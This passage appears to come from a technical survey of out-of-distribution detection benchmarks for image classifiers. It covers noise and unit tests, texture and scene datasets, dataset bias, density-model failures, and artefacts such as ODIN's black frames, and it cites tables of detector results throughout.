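| Borrowed images | CIFAR-10: MSP | CIFAR-10: Gram | CIFAR-100: MSP | CIFAR-100: Gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 43.5 | 100 | 18.2 | 100 |
| Rademacher noise | 48.3 | 100 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Blobs | 52.9 | 99.8 | 38.4 | 98.6 |
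| Textures | 37.0 | 85.3 | 19.9 | 68.5 |
| The other CIFAR set | 36.8 | 29.8 | 19.0 | 11.4 |

With CIFAR-100 as the training data, the Gram detector rejects all of the noise and nearly all of the blobs, but only 11.4% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, which is not far above chance and worse than MSP. Sastry and Oore acknowledge that the method performs poorly on outliers close to the training data. They also found that the lower layers separated the datasets much better than the higher ones in every combination they tried. This fits the idea that the detector relies on local patterns, which differ greatly between noise and photographs but much less between two sets of small object photographs.

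### Why a classifier can be confident far from its training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) showed in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* that a classifier's confidence can stay high as its inputs become stranger. Abdelzad and colleagues summarise the result as meaning that softmax-based detectors cannot avoid high class probabilities for inputs far from the training distribution, and that the problem is inherent to deep networks.

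The reason lies in the ReLU, a common building block that outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input on unchanged when it is positive. As long as every ReLU stays either on or off, the network only multiplies and adds, so each logit is a linear function of the input. Now take an image and multiply all of its values by a growing number α. Some ReLUs will switch on or off along the way. But there are only finitely many on-off patterns, and a straight path never returns to a pattern it has left, so beyond some α the pattern stays fixed. From there on, the logit of each class k follows a straight line:

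z_k = s_k α + c_k

Unless two classes tie for the steepest slope s_k, the gap between the highest logit and the rest grows without limit, and the top softmax probability approaches 100%.

Suppose two classes have logits 2α + 1 and α + 3. At α = 1 the logits are 3 and 4, and the second class gets a softmax probability of 73%. At α = 5 they are 11 and 8, and the first class gets 95%. At α = 10 they are 21 and 13, and the first class gets 99.97%, though the input doesn't resemble that class any more than before in any useful sense. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature, as ODIN does, delays the rise in confidence but doesn't prevent it.

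Real images can't be that far away, because pixel values end at black and white. The argument shows that distance alone doesn't guarantee low confidence from such a network, but researchers still have to measure how confident a particular classifier is about noise within the permitted range. In Abdelzad and colleagues' tests, MSP's AUROC on uniform noise was 8% with one CIFAR-100 network and 73% with another.

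The argument also applies only to class probabilities. Detectors that measure distance in the network's features are unreliable too, because strange inputs don't always end up far from every class.

### The 17 unit tests of NINCO

In software engineering, a unit test checks that one small part of a program does what it should. Bitterwolf and colleagues applied the idea to OOD detection and published 17 "OOD unit-tests", some existing and some new, alongside the NINCO photographs. Each test has 400 synthetic images, with sizes and file formats copied from random ImageNet images. A strong detector should pass every test. A detector that accepts 95% of ID images fails a test if it also accepts more than 10% of the synthetic images (40 of 400).

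They ran these tests on ImageNet-1K classifiers from 2023 or earlier, combined with a range of detection methods. Three feature-based methods did especially badly, each failing several tests on at least 21 of the 26 models. These were the Mahalanobis detector; relative Mahalanobis, which subtracts the image's distance from the training data as a whole; and ViM, which combines the logits with a measure of how far the features stray from the directions in which training features mostly vary.

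The table shows the percentage of images accepted in five of the tests. ViT is a vision transformer and ConvNeXt is a convolutional network. "Pretrained" means the model first learned from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes.

| Model and detector | Black | White | Grey | Single colour | Rademacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, pretrained: ViM | 0 | 100 | 46.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
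| ViT, pretrained: Mahalanobis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-1K only: ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-1K only: Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained: ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 41.2 |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained: Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.8 | 42.5 |

On all three models, MSP and a method based on cosine similarity accepted none of these images. The cosine method compares the direction of an image's features with a direction for each class and ignores the features' length. But on another of the tests, the ConvNeXt without pretraining accepted 60.5% of the images with MSP and 27.5% with cosine similarity. The cosine method failed several tests on only 7 of the 26 models.

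Pretraining generally reduced the number of failures. Bitterwolf and colleagues write that, on black, white and grey images, the three feature-based methods are trustworthy only with ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the BiT family of convolutional networks, and a pretrained EfficientNet-V2. Even that seems slightly too favorable to ViM, which accepted every white image and nearly half of the grey ones on the pretrained ViT. Among ViTs of the same size but different training, only the one with conventional ImageNet-21K pretraining passed all of the unit tests when combined with relative Mahalanobis.

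The result of Hein and colleagues is about softmax confidence and does not explain these failures, since MSP rejected the images that Mahalanobis accepted. The explanation may be geometric. Suppose a network has 1,000 unrelated features, each scaled to have a variance of 1 within a class. An ordinary ID image differs a little from its class average on every feature, and these differences add up to a squared distance of about 1,000. An image with no recognisable parts might leave most features at a middle value, perhaps half a standard deviation from the nearest class average on each one. Its squared distance would be 1,000 × 0.25 = 250, so the detector would score it as more typical than nearly any real photograph.

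If this happens, one cause is checking only whether a distance is too large. Sastry and Oore's detector also penalises values that are too small, which might help with flat images, but their synthetic test sets did not include black and white images.

### Counting failures instead of averaging scores

Bitterwolf and colleagues leave the unit tests out of their summary scores and recommend reporting the number of failures next to the results on photographs. Averaging can hide a complete failure on one test. A detector that accepts every black image but rejects everything in the other 16 tests would have a mean error rate of only 5.9%. If black images became a 65th class alongside NINCO's 64 classes of photographs, accepting all of them would raise the mean error by at most 1.5 percentage points. Easy synthetic sets can also make an average look better, as they did for the CIFAR-100 classifier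 with Outlier Exposure.

These tests also have less variety than the number of images suggests. Once the network's software has resized them, 400 black images are practically the same image 400 times. As expected, all the published figures for black and white images in the selection above are exactly 0% or 100%, so a pass or a fail describes these results better than a percentage.

The 10% limit is a suggestion, and users can set their own. In the results that Bitterwolf and colleagues selected for their main text, no detector accepted between 3% and 13% of the images in any test, so any limit in that range would give the same verdicts.

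A count of failures may include a single weakness three times, because the ConvNeXt detectors that failed on black images also failed on white and grey ones. Dropping the seemingly redundant tests would still be a mistake. With the pretrained ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis accepted only 2.8% of the single-colour images but all of the black, white and grey ones. A test with only assorted colours would have missed this failure on the flat images that a broken camera is perhaps most likely to produce. The individual results are therefore more useful than the total, and Bitterwolf and colleagues advise checking each detector separately.

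The practical argument for these tests is that a camera malfunction or a blocked view could produce such images in real use. A simple program can spot a black frame before it reaches the classifier, without an OOD detector, but handling every fault this way would require an engineer to anticipate them all. An OOD detector is meant to catch inputs that nobody anticipated.

A more serious objection to testing with black images is that most camera faults are less extreme. A project website at ISTA, a research institute in Austria, shows test images with poor focus, sensor noise, defective pixels, and too little or too much exposure. A slightly dark photograph of a dog is only a covariate shift for a classifier with a dog class, and rejecting it may well be the wrong response. A detector that correctly rejects a completely black image, where no dog is visible, could still behave badly on images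 that are less dark.

Passing these checks is weak evidence that a detector works, since a rule based on neighbouring pixels can reject random noise without recognising anything. A failure is much more informative, and an engineer who plans to use Mahalanobis with a ConvNeXt on camera images should know that the pair accepts black frames, even if it does well on photographs of unfamiliar animals.

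## What texture and scene photographs measure

The neighbouring-pixel rule that catches random noise would accept most texture and scene photographs, so they are a harder and more realistic test than noise. But people assembled these collections for purposes other than testing anomaly detection. The labels describe a surface with an adjective or name a kind of place. They don't identify the objects in the picture, which a researcher needs to know when the classifier under test sorts objects.

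### How Describable Textures came about

In *Describing Textures in the Wild*, Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2013) wanted programs to describe surfaces in everyday words, such as "striped" for a shirt or "veined" for a butterfly's wing. One intended use was searching catalogues of wallpaper and bedding.

"Describing Textures in the Wild" starts with 98 words from an earlier psychological study. It drops words about the shape of a surface, such as "corrugated", and words that don't clearly correspond to anything visible, such as "messy". It also merges near-synonyms such as "coiled" and "corkscrewed". This leaves 47 adjectives, including "striped", "knitted", "cobwebbed" and "freckled".

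The researchers searched Google and Flickr for the adjectives and related terms and downloaded about 100,000 images. Paid online workers removed images that were poor quality or not almost entirely filled by a texture. Three workers then voted on the candidates for each adjective, and the researchers checked a shortlist of about 200. They kept 120 images per adjective, or 5,640 in all.

The adjectives don't identify a material or an object. "Veined", for example, fits both leaves and marble. The images can also contain recognizable objects even when a texture fills the frame. *Describing Textures using Natural Language* (2020), which collected people's own descriptions of these images, dropped every "freckled" and "potholed" image because most of them show human faces or road scenes and the descriptions rarely mention texture. Those two adjectives account for 240 images, about 4% of the dataset.

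### Where the scene collections come from

SUN is a 2010 benchmark for scene recognition, the task of identifying the type of place a photograph shows, such as an abbey or a zoo. It has more than 100,000 photographs. Places has the same purpose and contains about 10 million.

LSUN, from 2015, was partly an experiment in reducing the human work of labelling. People labelled some of the images, and a neural network learned from their answers and helped to label the rest. iSUN, from the same year, comes from *TurkerGaze*, a project that used people's webcams to track their eyes and find out which parts of a picture attract attention. Its photographs come from SUN, so a test that uses both SUN and iSUN draws on the same source twice.

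A scene label describes the picture as a whole. A picture labelled "kitchen" may or may not show a toaster, so you can't tell from the label whether a classifier with a toaster class should recognise something in it.

### The four-set test for ImageNet

Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, needed a test for classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, because most earlier work had used small pictures and few classes. They combined photographs from four sources:

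- **iNaturalist**, a collection of plant and animal photographs: 10,000 images of 110 plant species that are not ImageNet classes, among them raspberry and avocado.
- **SUN**: 10,000 images from 50 nature-related categories, such as forest and iceberg. Huang and Li picked these by hand because SUN and ImageNet have some categories in common.
- **Places**: 10,000 images from 50 categories that they judged to be absent from ImageNet.
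- **Textures**: all 5,640 images of Describable Textures.

They selected categories by name, which works reasonably well for plant species. They made no selection for Textures, where the names would have helped little. "Honeycombed" and "cobwebbed" suggest overlap with the ImageNet classes for honeycombs and spider webs, but one can't tell from "striped" that a picture might show a zebra, another ImageNet class.

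Huang, Geng and Li (2021) reused the test in the same year in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, and *Retrieval-Augmented Prompt for OOD Detection* (2025) calls it the standard benchmark. The older sets are also still used. In *TASTE*, Kozyra and Reinert (2026) tested ImageNet classifiers with SVHN, LSUN, iSUN, Textures and Places365, which they enlarged to ImageNet's resolution and called classical OOD datasets.

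The four-set test's summary score is a plain average over the sets. Huang and Li note that Places covers similar concepts to SUN, so scenes make up half of the score. Textures is smaller than the other sets, so one texture photograph counts about 1.8 times as much as one scene photograph. A more serious limitation is that none of the four sets consists of unfamiliar animals or manufactured things, although most ImageNet classes are one or the other. Only the plant set contains new object classes in the usual sense.

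### What a rejection shows

An ImageNet photograph usually shows a main object against a background, while a texture photograph often has neither. A detector could therefore reject many textures because nothing stands out in the middle of the frame. It would probably reject many photographs of forests for the same reason, and it would accept an unknown animal that stood in the centre. Its high score on Textures would reflect how the photographs are composed and would not show that it can detect new kinds of object.

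The label "striped" can apply both to images a detector should accept and to images it should reject, so it doesn't show which acceptances are errors. Suppose an image with this label shows a zebra, an ImageNet classifier predicts "zebra" with a probability of 95%, and the detector accepts the image. Both are right, but the test records an error because the image belongs to Textures. If the image is a close-up of the zebra's flank, the case is less clear. Most people would still say "zebra", though the outline, legs and head are missing. If the image shows a striped curtain and the classifier makes the same prediction with the same probability, the classifier is wrong and the detector should have rejected the image.

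A street scene raises a different problem because it can contain objects from the classifier's own classes. A Places365 photograph of a street may show a parked car, for example, and CIFAR-10 has an automobile class. The scene label is correct, but that doesn't make "automobile" wrong. If the car fills half the picture, accepting the photograph is reasonable. If the car is tiny, especially after the photograph is shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, rejecting it seems better. In between, the right answer depends on the application. A program that files photographs by their main subject should perhaps reject the street, but one that looks for cars should accept it.

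Huang and Li chose nature scenes for their SUN test set, which avoids much of the problem of known objects appearing in the photographs, though a forest can still contain a bird. Nature scenes are also closer to some of the training classes, because ImageNet has a small group of geological formations, such as cliffs and volcanoes. An iceberg is arguably more similar to those than a sweater is. The known objects in these sets can be counted, but even if there were none, it would still be unclear what the detector had responded to.

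How hard a texture or scene is to detect also depends on the training classes. Huang and Li trained the same type of network on random selections of ImageNet classes and tested MSP on the same photographs from the four sets each time. When MSP accepted 95% of ID images, it also wrongly accepted an average of 17% of the OOD images with 50 training classes and 77% with 1,000. This is probably because a surface or landscape is more likely to resemble one of the training classes when there are more of them.

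### Does texture bias make textures harder to reject?

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos and colleagues altered photographs so that shape and texture indicated different classes, for example by giving a cat the skin of an elephant. People mostly classified these images by shape, whereas convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified them by texture. A network trained on pictures with altered textures relied much more on shape, so the bias isn't inevitable in such networks.

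Texture and object recognition are closely related. Cimpoi and colleagues had already found that image features developed for recognising objects described textures better than features designed for textures.

Texture bias might make textures harder to reject. If a network recognises zebras mainly by their stripes, a striped curtain has most of what it needs to be confidently labelled a zebra. But texture bias might also make textures easier to reject, because a network that is sensitive to texture should produce unusual features for a surface unlike anything in its training images. Both can be true because confidence and distance in feature space are separate measurements. The network could assign the curtain a high probability of being a zebra even if the curtain's features lie far from those of the average zebra.

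As a rough check, the table gives the percentage of OOD images that each detector accepted when it accepted 95% of ImageNet images. The ResNet figures come from Huang and Li and the DenseNet figures from Huang and colleagues. MOS, Huang and Li's detector, sorts the 1,000 classes into eight groups, such as animals, plants and artifacts, and adds an option called "others" to each group. It rejects an image if "others" has a high probability in every group.

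| Network and detector | iNaturalist plants | SUN | Places | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, MSP | 63.7 | 80.0 | 81.4 | 82.7 |
| ResNet, Mahalanobis | 96.3 | 88.4 | 89.8 | 52.2 |
| ResNet, MOS | 9.3 | 40.6 | 49.5 | 60.4 |
| DenseNet, MSP | 48.6 | 69.4 | 71.4 | 68.5 |
| DenseNet, Mahalanobis | 97.4 | 98.2 | 97.3 | 62.8 |

With MSP, textures were the hardest set for the ResNet but slightly easier than both scene sets for the DenseNet. Textures and scenes differed by at most three percentage points, so there is no sign that texture bias makes textures especially hard for MSP. Textures were by far the easiest set for Mahalanobis, which measures distance in the features, on both networks, although it still classified more than half of them as in-distribution. This fits the idea that texture-sensitive features place unfamiliar surfaces far from the training classes.

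MOS did best on plants and worst on textures, possibly because of how it is trained. The training examples of "others" for each group are pictures from the other groups. These are all ImageNet pictures, mostly of objects, so the model is not trained to predict "others" for a bare surface.

None of these experiments measured texture bias, so the explanations remain guesses. A proper test would take two networks that differ only in how much they rely on texture and compare how many of the texture photographs each one rejects.

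### Textures in more recent models

Many newer detectors use CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP represents images and text in the same feature space, so it can classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a zebra". A common CLIP-based detector, Maximum Concept Matching, turns these similarities into probabilities with a softmax and rejects the picture if the highest probability is too low. It works much like MSP, but uses class names in place of a trained output layer.

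*Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo et al., 2025) tested this detector on the four sets with ImageNet's class names. With a 12-layer vision transformer, the detector did worst on textures, accepting 57.3% of them, compared with 43.7% of Places, 37.4% of SUN and 30.7% of the plants. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (Lee, Cao et al., 2025) also reports that a vision-language model performs poorly on textures, and links this to how close the textures lie to the ImageNet pictures in a two-dimensional map of the model's features. Such maps discard most of the dimensions, so the closeness is suggestive at best.

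Meza De la Jara and colleagues then averaged the detector's score over the last layer and a few earlier ones. They chose the layers by looking for a combination that gave tightly grouped scores on ImageNet pictures, without using any OOD images. The share of accepted textures fell from 57.3% to 25.5%, and results on the plant and Places images also improved, but the share of accepted SUN scenes rose from 37.4% to 45.6%.

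They also examined which kinds of concept each layer represents. Words for colours and textures matched best in early layers, typically layers 2 to 5, and words for objects and activities in layers 9 to 12. That would explain why the last layer alone does poorly on textures, since much of the surface information is stronger in earlier layers. But it isn't a complete explanation, because they report larger gains on scenes than on textures when they discuss other versions of CLIP and other ways of using text.

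*Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) also gives a reason to doubt that networks process textures at any particular depth. It compares how pretrained networks transform texture and object images from layer to layer. The amount of change at each layer followed almost the same profile for both kinds of image, with a median correlation of 0.993. The profiles for how much each layer helps to separate the classes were far less similar, with a correlation of 0.350. Different networks also separated the 47 textures in rather different orders. A layer that works well for detecting textures in one model may therefore be a poor choice in another.

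These studies do not settle whether CLIP would classify an image by its texture or its shape when the two conflict. They show that a recent model can be worse at detecting textures as out-of-distribution than scenes, although textures look less like typical ImageNet pictures to a person.

### Are textures semantic?

Researchers describe Textures in different terms. *Chaotic Contrastive Learning for Robust Texture Classification* (2026) calls the images "highly semantic and diverse", and *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) uses them as pictures with well-defined semantic content. Huang and Li describe them only as images of textural patterns, and *Representation Trajectories Matters* stresses that the 47 classes are texture attributes, not object identities. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes Textures among its OOD sets and describes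 OOD inputs in general as a semantic shift.

Part of the difference comes from the choice of comparison. *Chaotic Contrastive Learning* compares Describable Textures with other texture collections, such as close-ups of plants and photographs taken under controlled conditions. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* compares Describable Textures with random black and white pixels and with synthetic patterns. A web photograph of lace or honeycomb is rich in meaning compared with any of these, but not compared with a photograph of a harbour.

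The word "semantic" also has two uses. Cimpoi and colleagues called their adjectives semantic attributes, meaning that people can name them. In OOD detection, "semantic" usually refers to the classes, which for an object classifier are objects. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by describing the labels as reflecting shared human perception rather than low-level image statistics or object names. This seems the most accurate description, but it doesn't determine whether a particular image is OOD. A close-up of woven cloth with no recognisable object is a semantic shift for an object classifier, and its unusual composition and pattern add a covariate shift.

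The description chosen for Textures can affect how people read the results. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, treats Textures as far-OOD because its images differ in structure from photographs of objects. Readers who expect a far set to be easy will see a 57% error rate as a serious failure, while those who think the images are rich in meaning, and so more likely to resemble a training class, may be less surprised. Neither expectation is reliable, because Textures was the hardest set for CLIP's usual detector and the easiest for Mahalanobis.

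### The case for using them

Texture and scene sets have advantages over noise because they consist of photographs, with the usual irregularities of lighting and focus. A phone pressed against a sweater or a robot facing a carpet could produce something very like a texture image. When a user points the camera at a landscape, an object classifier should also be able to reject the image.

The collections are public, and Huang and Li published the names of the categories they selected, so others can repeat the test. The images are also varied. Describable Textures covers 47 kinds of surface, and its images come from many photographers, so a detector can't easily succeed by learning the look of one camera.

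Nobody chose the texture, scene and plant images to defeat a particular model. Cimpoi and colleagues finished their texture collection before any of the detectors in the table existed, and the selection rules that Huang and Li describe for the scenes and plants depend on category names, not on a classifier's mistakes. ImageNet-O contains 2,000 images from classes outside ImageNet-1K. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* explains that the dataset's makers selected images that ImageNet classifiers misclassified with high confidence. This guarantees a hard test for those classifiers, but it may be unfair to detectors that rely on similar ones.

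These advantages matter most when nobody knows what a classifier will encounter, but people often know a good deal about what to expect in a particular application. Lee, Yang and colleagues point out that a self-driving car may well meet an unfamiliar type of vehicle but will hardly ever see a medical scan. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* uses photographs of flowers as the near-OOD set for its plant-disease classifiers and describes them as the most relevant test in practice, since a system that can't tell a flower from a diseased leaf would be unreliable on a farm.

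## Separating datasets without recognising their content

Suppose a classifier learns from high-quality dog photographs from one website, and a researcher tests its detector on heavily compressed apple photographs from another. The detector could separate the two groups by their compression artefacts alone. Resolution, framing and colour can also reveal the source of an image.

### Naming the source of an image

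In 2011, Torralba and Efros introduced a game called "Name That Dataset", in which a program guesses which dataset a single image came from. Their program used hand-designed descriptions of edges and layout to choose among 12 datasets, and it did clearly better than the roughly 8% expected from chance. No program could do that if every dataset were a fair sample of the visual world. Torralba and Efros called the problem dataset bias and traced it to differences in content, photographic style and framing. They also found that a program that had learned to recognise cars in one dataset often did poorly on cars in another.

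Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three much larger collections: YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC (captioned images from across the internet) and DataComp (captioned images from a crawl of the web). After training on a million images from each, a network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty researchers with a machine-learning background averaged only 45.4%, even with unlimited time to browse labelled examples. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. As a control, Liu and He drew three random samples from YFCC and treated them as three datasets. Accuracy on new images stayed at the level of guessing, as expected for samples from the same dataset.

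They then tested whether the network relied on content or on traces of how the images were made. They damaged all the training and test images. Accuracy was still 80.2% after strong colour changes, 78.1% after blurring and 75.1% after adding noise. Shrinking the images to 32 × 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR images, lowered it to 68.4%. The network had also learned something about content, since a simple classifier using its features sorted ImageNet's 1,000 classes with 27.7% accuracy, compared with 6.7% using features from a network with random weights. Liu and He conclude that low-level traces are not the main explanation, but say the exact form of the bias remains largely unclear.

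Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring*, disagree. The images in the three collections tend to have different original sizes, and shrinking a large image to a network's input size leaves different traces from enlarging a small one. Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks on the same collections, with accuracies of 84% to 87%, then tested them on computer-generated textures. They made 1,000 textures at 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, and each network attributed between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. When they made the textures at 640 × 640 pixels, a common size in CC, the networks attributed only 226 to 260 to DataComp and about half to CC. Because the textures had no content, this is good evidence that the networks use traces of the original size.

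It is harder to say how much of the accuracy depends on those traces. When Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank every image to 112 × 112 pixels and then enlarged it to 224 × 224, accuracy fell to between 68% and 72%, still more than twice the rate for guessing. Shrinking the images also removes fine detail, so the traces may not account for the whole drop.

They also sorted the images into three clusters without using the dataset labels. They used features from DINOv2, a network trained to give similar features to differently cropped and coloured versions of the same image. When each cluster was matched to a dataset in the best possible way, 47.0% of the images were assigned correctly. They infer that the collections differ little in content. This seems too strong, because a simple classifier trained with the dataset labels reached 66.9% on the same features, and clustering finds only the largest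 divisions in the data. For example, the clusters could separate indoor from outdoor pictures and miss a smaller difference in content between two collections.

These experiments show that datasets carry recognisable marks, but not that OOD detectors respond to them. The networks in the game are trained on images labelled with their source. An OOD detector usually isn't given any images from the borrowed dataset before the test, except for any used in tuning, so it can't learn directly which marks distinguish that dataset.

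### Simple rules that do well on the standard tests

Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, tested a detector that uses no neural network. They fitted a mixture of three bell curves to the pixel values of CIFAR-10 images, one colour channel at a time. The mixture assigns a high likelihood to common values and a low likelihood to rare ones, and the detector rejects images whose overall likelihood is low. It scores each pixel separately, so it can't recognise edges or objects.

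The table gives the rule's average precision, a way of computing AUPR, on ODIN's photographs. With groups of equal size, a random detector would score about 50%.

| Borrowed images | Average precision (%) |
|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, patches | 96.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet, shrunk | 99.0 |
| LSUN, patches | 58.1 |
| LSUN, shrunk | 99.8 |
| iSUN, shrunk | 99.2 |

On four of the five sets, the rule compares very well with detectors published at the time. Ahmed and Courville then left one CIFAR-10 class out of training, treated its images as OOD, and repeated this for all ten classes. The rule's average precision was 11.2%, where a random detector would get about 10% because one test image in ten was OOD. MSP reached 34.9% and ODIN 36.6%.

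A rule that is practically useless for finding new classes can therefore score 99% on shrunken scenes. ODIN doesn't necessarily get its scores in the same way, since it did much better than the rule on the held-out classes. The scene and Tiny ImageNet tests can't show this difference between the two.

The rule did badly on the LSUN patches because most of them have a uniform colour and texture. Such patches contain few rare pixel values, so the rule classifies them as typical images. Ahmed and Courville therefore tried another rule, which measures the total strength of the edges in an image and rejects images with weak edges. It had an average precision of about 87.5%. Comparing it with a detector fixed in advance would be unfair, because they chose it after looking at the patches. Still, the result shows that an obvious difference in appearance can be enough for a good score.

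### Why density models prefer house numbers

The bell-curve rule is a crude density model, a model that estimates how probable an image is under the training data. PixelCNN++ is a far more capable one that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it and multiplies the resulting probabilities. Detecting outliers by rejecting improbable images gives very uneven results, even with PixelCNN++. In Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, the PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 detected Gaussian noise perfectly but not Rademacher noise, and its AUROC on SVHN was only 15.8%. It assigned a higher probability to a random house number than to a random CIFAR-10 photograph 84% of the time. Rejecting probable images instead would work better on house numbers, but it would accept all of the Gaussian noise.

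Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, explained such results by comparing the mean and variance of the datasets. In Ahmed and Courville's summary, one distribution "sits inside" another if it has a similar mean but a lower variance, and the wider distribution can then assign it a higher likelihood. Ahmed and Courville suspect the same thing happened with the LSUN patches.

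A single pixel value is enough to see why. Suppose the model is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the values from another dataset have the same mean but variance τ². Their average log-likelihood is:

−½ log(2πσ²) − τ² / (2σ²)

The first term is the same for every dataset, so a smaller τ² always gives a higher average. With σ² = 1, the second term is −0.5 for the training data and −0.125 for a dataset with τ² = 0.25. This difference of 0.375 per value adds up to 1,152 over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-sized image if the model treats them as independent. House-number images vary less in brightness and colour than CIFAR-10 photographs, so this effect raises their average.

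An image can be more probable than the training data without resembling it. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, but nobody would expect to see it. Ordinary sequences have about 600 heads. Each is less probable, but there are vastly more of them. Similarly, a flat image at the average colour can have a very high likelihood without being a typical photograph.

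Serrà and colleagues (2020), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, explained the results by the complexity of the images. Each pixel of a smooth image is easy to predict from its neighbours, so the image gets a high likelihood whatever it shows. It also compresses to a small file, and Serrà and colleagues used this to correct the score:

S = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

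The first term is the number of bits needed to store image x with an ideal code based on the model's probabilities. L(x) is the number of bits that a general-purpose compressor such as PNG needs. A higher S is more anomalous. If the model needs 9,000 bits for a photograph of a truck and PNG needs 18,000, then S = −9,000. If the model needs 6,000 bits for a house number and PNG needs 10,000, then S = −4,000. The house number has the higher likelihood, but the corrected score marks it as more anomalous because the model saves fewer bits compared with PNG.

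The two explanations overlap, because images with little variation are often smooth. But shuffling the pixels of a photograph makes it much harder to compress without changing the mean or variance of its pixel values. Complexity may also help to explain the two noise results, because Rademacher noise needs only one bit per value, while Gaussian noise with many brightness levels needs several.

### A black frame and faulty resizing

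Researchers introduced some of the differences between datasets themselves when they prepared the tests. Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, noticed that every patch in ODIN's downloadable Tiny ImageNet and LSUN sets had a black frame two pixels wide, which they think was a mistake. The files measure 36 × 36 pixels, so the frame takes up 272 of 1,296 pixels, or 21% of the image. Many later papers used the same files.

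They removed the frame and compared the results. The table gives AUROCs in percent, first with the frame and then without it, for networks trained on CIFAR-100. The cosine detector is their own method and uses cosine similarity.

| Network and patches | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, Tiny ImageNet | 83.7 → 79.3 | 94.5 → 88.5 | 93.0 → 93.2 | 97.9 → 97.3 |
| DenseNet, LSUN | 82.9 → 78.5 | 94.7 → 87.9 | 91.7 → 85.4 | 96.7 → 95.5 |
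| Wide ResNet, Tiny ImageNet | 84.5 → 80.9 | 91.7 → 87.1 | 92.6 → 96.5 | 96.8 → 95.9 |
| Wide ResNet, LSUN | 81.9 → 79.2 | 91.8 → 88.1 | 80.5 → 91.1 | 96.1 → 94.9 |

MSP and ODIN did worse without the erroneous black frame in all of these tests and in the four corresponding tests with CIFAR-10. Mahalanobis did better without it in seven of the eight. It isn't clear why the frame would make images harder for Mahalanobis to reject.

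The frame also affects ODIN's best-known result, for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with Tiny ImageNet patches. The accuracies that Techapanurak and colleagues report imply that, at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, ODIN wrongly accepted 5.8% of the patches with the frame and 17.1% without it. For MSP, the figures are 37.3% and 45.9%. Without the frame, ODIN still accepts fewer patches than MSP, but its error rate is about three times as high as with the frame.

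The shrunken LSUN and ImageNet sets have a different fault, which is that resizing left artefacts in the images. *CSI* (Tack et al., 2020), a paper on detecting new kinds of image, reports these artefacts and introduces corrected versions of the sets.

Shrinking a photograph can easily create such artefacts. To reduce one from 256 × 256 pixels to 32 × 32, a program can average each block of 8 × 8 pixels or keep one pixel from each block. Keeping one pixel makes edges jagged and fine patterns speckled, because neighbouring pixels in the small image were eight pixels apart in the original. It also preserves very bright and very dark values that averaging would soften. A detector could reject such an image for its graininess even if it showed an ordinary dog. This might partly explain why the bell-curve rule, which cannot recognise objects, scored 99% or more on every shrunken set.

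Correcting the files removes the faults that people have noticed. But photographs from two sources can still differ in lighting, framing and compression, and no one can correct every such difference.

### Counting a dog as a dog, whatever its source

*Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) kept the borrowed photographs but changed their labels. In the usual test of a CIFAR-10 classifier, every Tiny ImageNet picture counts as OOD, including Chihuahuas and golden retrievers, even though CIFAR-10 has a dog class. A detector gets a perfect score only if it accepts CIFAR-10's dogs and rejects Tiny ImageNet's.

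Yang and colleagues relabelled the Tiny ImageNet images in two steps. They first picked out the classes that match a CIFAR-10 class, such as tabby and Persian cats, and counted all of their images as ID. Then they searched the other classes for images that contain an object from a CIFAR-10 class. In total, they moved 1,207 of the 10,000 images to the ID group.

The table shows how three detectors performed on Tiny ImageNet under the old and new labels, using DenseNets trained on CIFAR-10. FPR95 is the share of OOD images wrongly accepted. Energy scores an image by log Σ_j exp(z_j), which combines all the logits. MCD trains two output layers to disagree about auxiliary outlier images.

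| Detector | FPR95, old labels | FPR95, new labels | AUROC, old labels | AUROC, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 0.46 | 55.0 | 99.8 | 88.8 |
| Energy | 1.56 | 50.6 | 99.5 | 90.4 |
| MCD | 0.01 | 68.6 | 99.9 | 88.9 |

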